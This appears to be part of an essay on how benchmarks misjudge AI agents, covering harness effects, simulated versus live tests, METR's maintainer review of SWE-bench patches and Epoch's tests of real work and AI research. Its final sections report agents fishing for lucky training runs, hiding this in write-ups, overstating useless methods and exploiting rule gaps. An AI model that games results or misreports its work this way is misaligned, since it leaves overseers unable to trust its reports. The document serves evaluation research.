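Benchmarks can also make agents look weaker than they are when something unrelated to the ability under test lowers their scores. In July 2026, OpenAI found an example in ARC-AGI-3, where agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from its context. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older history, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games instead of 13.3% and produced one-sixth as much output.

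Sol's first score was lower partly because the harness kept discarding what Sol had worked out. An evaluator who saw only that score could easily have concluded that Sol was poor at learning from experience. The score still correctly measures Sol's performance in that harness, and it might be a reasonable guide for a company whose software discards the same information.

Obstacles such as CAPTCHAs usually affect tests on live websites more than generated tests. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which describes a benchmark for online shops, notes that later studies on live sites found agents completing far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested. It adds that a failure on a live site may come from the agent's limits or from the site, which may block an action or leave out necessary information. A CAPTCHA is incidental if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can compare prices,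 but it matters a great deal to a customer who wants the agent to buy something.

### What an artificial task can support

Generated tasks can refute a claim of general ability even if they don't resemble any job or predict performance at work. If a developer says that its agent reliably remembers instructions, and the agent repeatedly forgets five supplier names in a fair test, the claim is false as stated. Kapoor and colleagues' point about training does little to weaken this argument. Practising on a generator should raise an agent's score, so it is a reason to distrust successes much more than failures.

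However, refuting a broad claim this way does not refute narrower ones. The agent may still do well at a company that always keeps the supplier list on screen, and the test does not measure how often the problem would arise elsewhere.

*SYNCR* (2026) describes its benchmark of generated questions, which require comparing several videos, as a unit test. It argues that a model that cannot reason about clear, simulated objects will "inevitably fail" on noisy real footage. Its own results suggest that this claim is too strong. InternVL3.5 4B, a small open model, averaged 26.3% on the simulated videos, barely above the 24.4% expected from guessing. Yet it scored 60.7% on comparison questions about real footage, only about 10 points behind the best of the 17 models in that experiment. The real questions may have required less of the same reasoning, or the footage may have contained other clues.

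Artificial tasks also help identify why an agent fails. In real company files, long supplier lists tend to come with more invoices and more currencies, but a generator can lengthen the list and leave everything else the same. Simulation also keeps the right answer from changing. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses simulated websites for tasks that involve collecting large amounts of information, because product listings and review counts on live sites change too often.

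Such an experiment can show that a longer list lowers this agent's score in this environment, but not that it would have the same effect in a real office, where the agent might have better notes or worse scans. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that evaluators choose an environment that suits the claim and name that environment when reporting the result. It answers the complaint that sandboxes are unrealistic by saying that controlled and live tests provide complementary evidence, and neither can replace the other.

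A failure on a simple task needs an explanation, especially if the agent does well on harder ones. In *SYNCR*, GPT-6 Astra answered every question about the order of events correctly but only 20% of the questions about comparing motion. Because the scores on comparing motion are close to the 25% expected from guessing, *SYNCR* concludes that current models have not learned to do it reliably.

That may be true of Astra, but Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 8% and Gemini-3-Flash 4%. A model that could not compare motion should still have been right about a quarter of the time by guessing. Something must have pushed these scores below chance, perhaps a misleading visual cue, a misreading of the question, or an error in the answer key or in the program that reads the answers. Even the majority vote of four people was right only 68% of the time. The result justifies an investigation, but the fault could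 be in the task.

### Comparing simulated and real scores

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robotics, sensibly holds that a simulated score can stand for real performance only once it agrees with real trials. Agreement can mean that agents get the same scores in both settings, that they rank in the same order, or that a weakness found in simulation also appears in real work. There is little direct evidence on whether agents' simulated and real results agree.

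The closest comparison is in *WebHarbor* (2026), which presents 153 imitations of websites. The researchers tested four agents on live websites, using the WebVoyager benchmark, and on imitations of the same sites. The agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on the imitations, which the researchers attribute to less interference from changing content and access restrictions. Because the gap varied so much between agents, subtracting a fixed amount from an agent's score on the imitations would not reliably predict its live score.

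All four agents finished in the same order in both settings, which is encouraging, but this would happen by chance one time in 24. The correlation between the scores (Pearson's *r*) was 0.8, but with only four agents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to almost 1, so the estimate is very imprecise. The imitations also copied real sites, and tasks that a program builds from scratch, such as a puzzle or an invoice folder, may predict real performance less well.

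*SYNCR* compared more models, but they answered questions about videos rather than working as agents. It ranked 17 open models by average score on the simulated videos and by scores on two kinds of questions about real footage. The rank correlation (Spearman's *ρ*, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical) was 0.86 for questions about time and 0.92 for comparisons. Larger models tend to do better at everything, but the correlations were still 0.78 and 0.87 after adjustment for size.

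These are strong correlations, but they can still mislead someone who is choosing between two models:

| Model | Simulated videos | Real footage, time | Real footage, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 34.3% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 28.3% | 64.0% | 65.9% |

A buyer who relied on the simulated score would choose InternVL, which is 9 points worse on questions about time. The researchers also acknowledge that general video understanding could produce the correlations by itself. The rankings would then agree even if the simulated tasks did not measure the specific skills they are meant to test.

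None of these comparisons tests whether a specific weakness carries over, which is what a developer who wants to repair an agent most needs to know. A researcher could test this by using results on generated tasks to predict which of several agents will forget instructions, and then counting how often each forgets them on real work.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A checker may also accept work that the intended user would reject. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The bug reports in SWE-bench Verified are real, so any gap between passing the checker and satisfying the user comes from the checker rather than from artificial tasks.

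METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. METR did not tell them where any patch came from.

The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their standards were either stricter than the original reviewers' or inconsistent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concludes that even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

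The unadjusted gap was 35 points and the models passed the tests on about 56% of their attempts, so the maintainers would have accepted about 21% of all attempts, or fewer than 40% of the passing patches. The adjusted gap is less certain than its standard error suggests, because METR treated the 68% figure for human patches as exact. That figure comes from only 47 patches, so the true value could be anywhere from about 53% to 81%, and the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points.

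The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the bug or for breaking other code. These are false passes, and better tests could catch many of them. Other patches worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were never meant to measure these qualities, so a benchmark that reports only test results can hide differences between models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests almost equally often (61 and 63 patches), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

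METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also fix many of the style problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents because a real project might require tests. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current agents.

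There is weak evidence that the maintainers' verdicts also improved more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

### Benchmark leaders on office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye describe tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which they graded by the standards they apply to people. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the test covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria.

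At the time, Astra also shared first place on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Fable 5.1 ranked lower, behind Claude Opus 5.5. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee. This is good evidence that a model can lead the benchmarks and still fall short at one organization's work. It is weaker evidence on whether benchmarks rank models correctly, because 11 tasks are too few to separate models with similar scores.

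### An open-ended task with a withheld result

An evaluator can also combine an open-ended task with a known result. The agent may solve the problem in any way it likes, but the evaluator already has a human solution that the agent has never seen, and measures both on the same scale. Epoch used this design in October 2026 to test whether agents could make a discovery in AI research. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

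The withheld result was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Epoch asked two agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results, and decide when to stop.

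Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time and counted only legitimate gains, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the agent claimed it did.

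The agents' write-ups gave a much better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method look good by luck. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The transcripts show that both agents recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol did not mention them in its write-up at all.

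Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, and they are unsure whether the agents were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. Someone who read only the write-ups would probably have believed both projects had succeeded.

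The withheld result proved that a much larger improvement was possible, much as a reference solver proves that a generated task has a solution. It also provided a reference point for judging the size of the agents' gains. But it did not reveal the repeated runs, which would also have raised the agents' measured scores. Epoch's researchers found those by reviewing the agents' work.

Fable 5 did better when it had a precise target. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an experiment in which models tried to reduce the time needed to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy. Fable 5 beat the previous best solution, though it also exploited gaps in the rules. We would expect this contrast if Kapoor and colleagues' objection is right, but the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, the classifier trains very quickly, so an agent can try many more ideas.

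Epoch's comparison is also demanding. People published SDPO because it worked, and many researchers with the same budget would probably have found nothing as good. Without results from human researchers, the test cannot show that the agents are worse than a typical researcher in the field. It also covers only one discovery, and Epoch describes the results as early.

Newer models created a further difficulty, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched for the term in the code Epoch supplied. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, which suggests that the agents had trouble implementing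 a good idea as well as finding one.

Astra's score was therefore mostly evidence of what it remembered rather than what it could discover. If a generated instance leaks, the generator's designer can replace it by changing the seed, but Epoch has to find another recent discovery that the next models have not read about.
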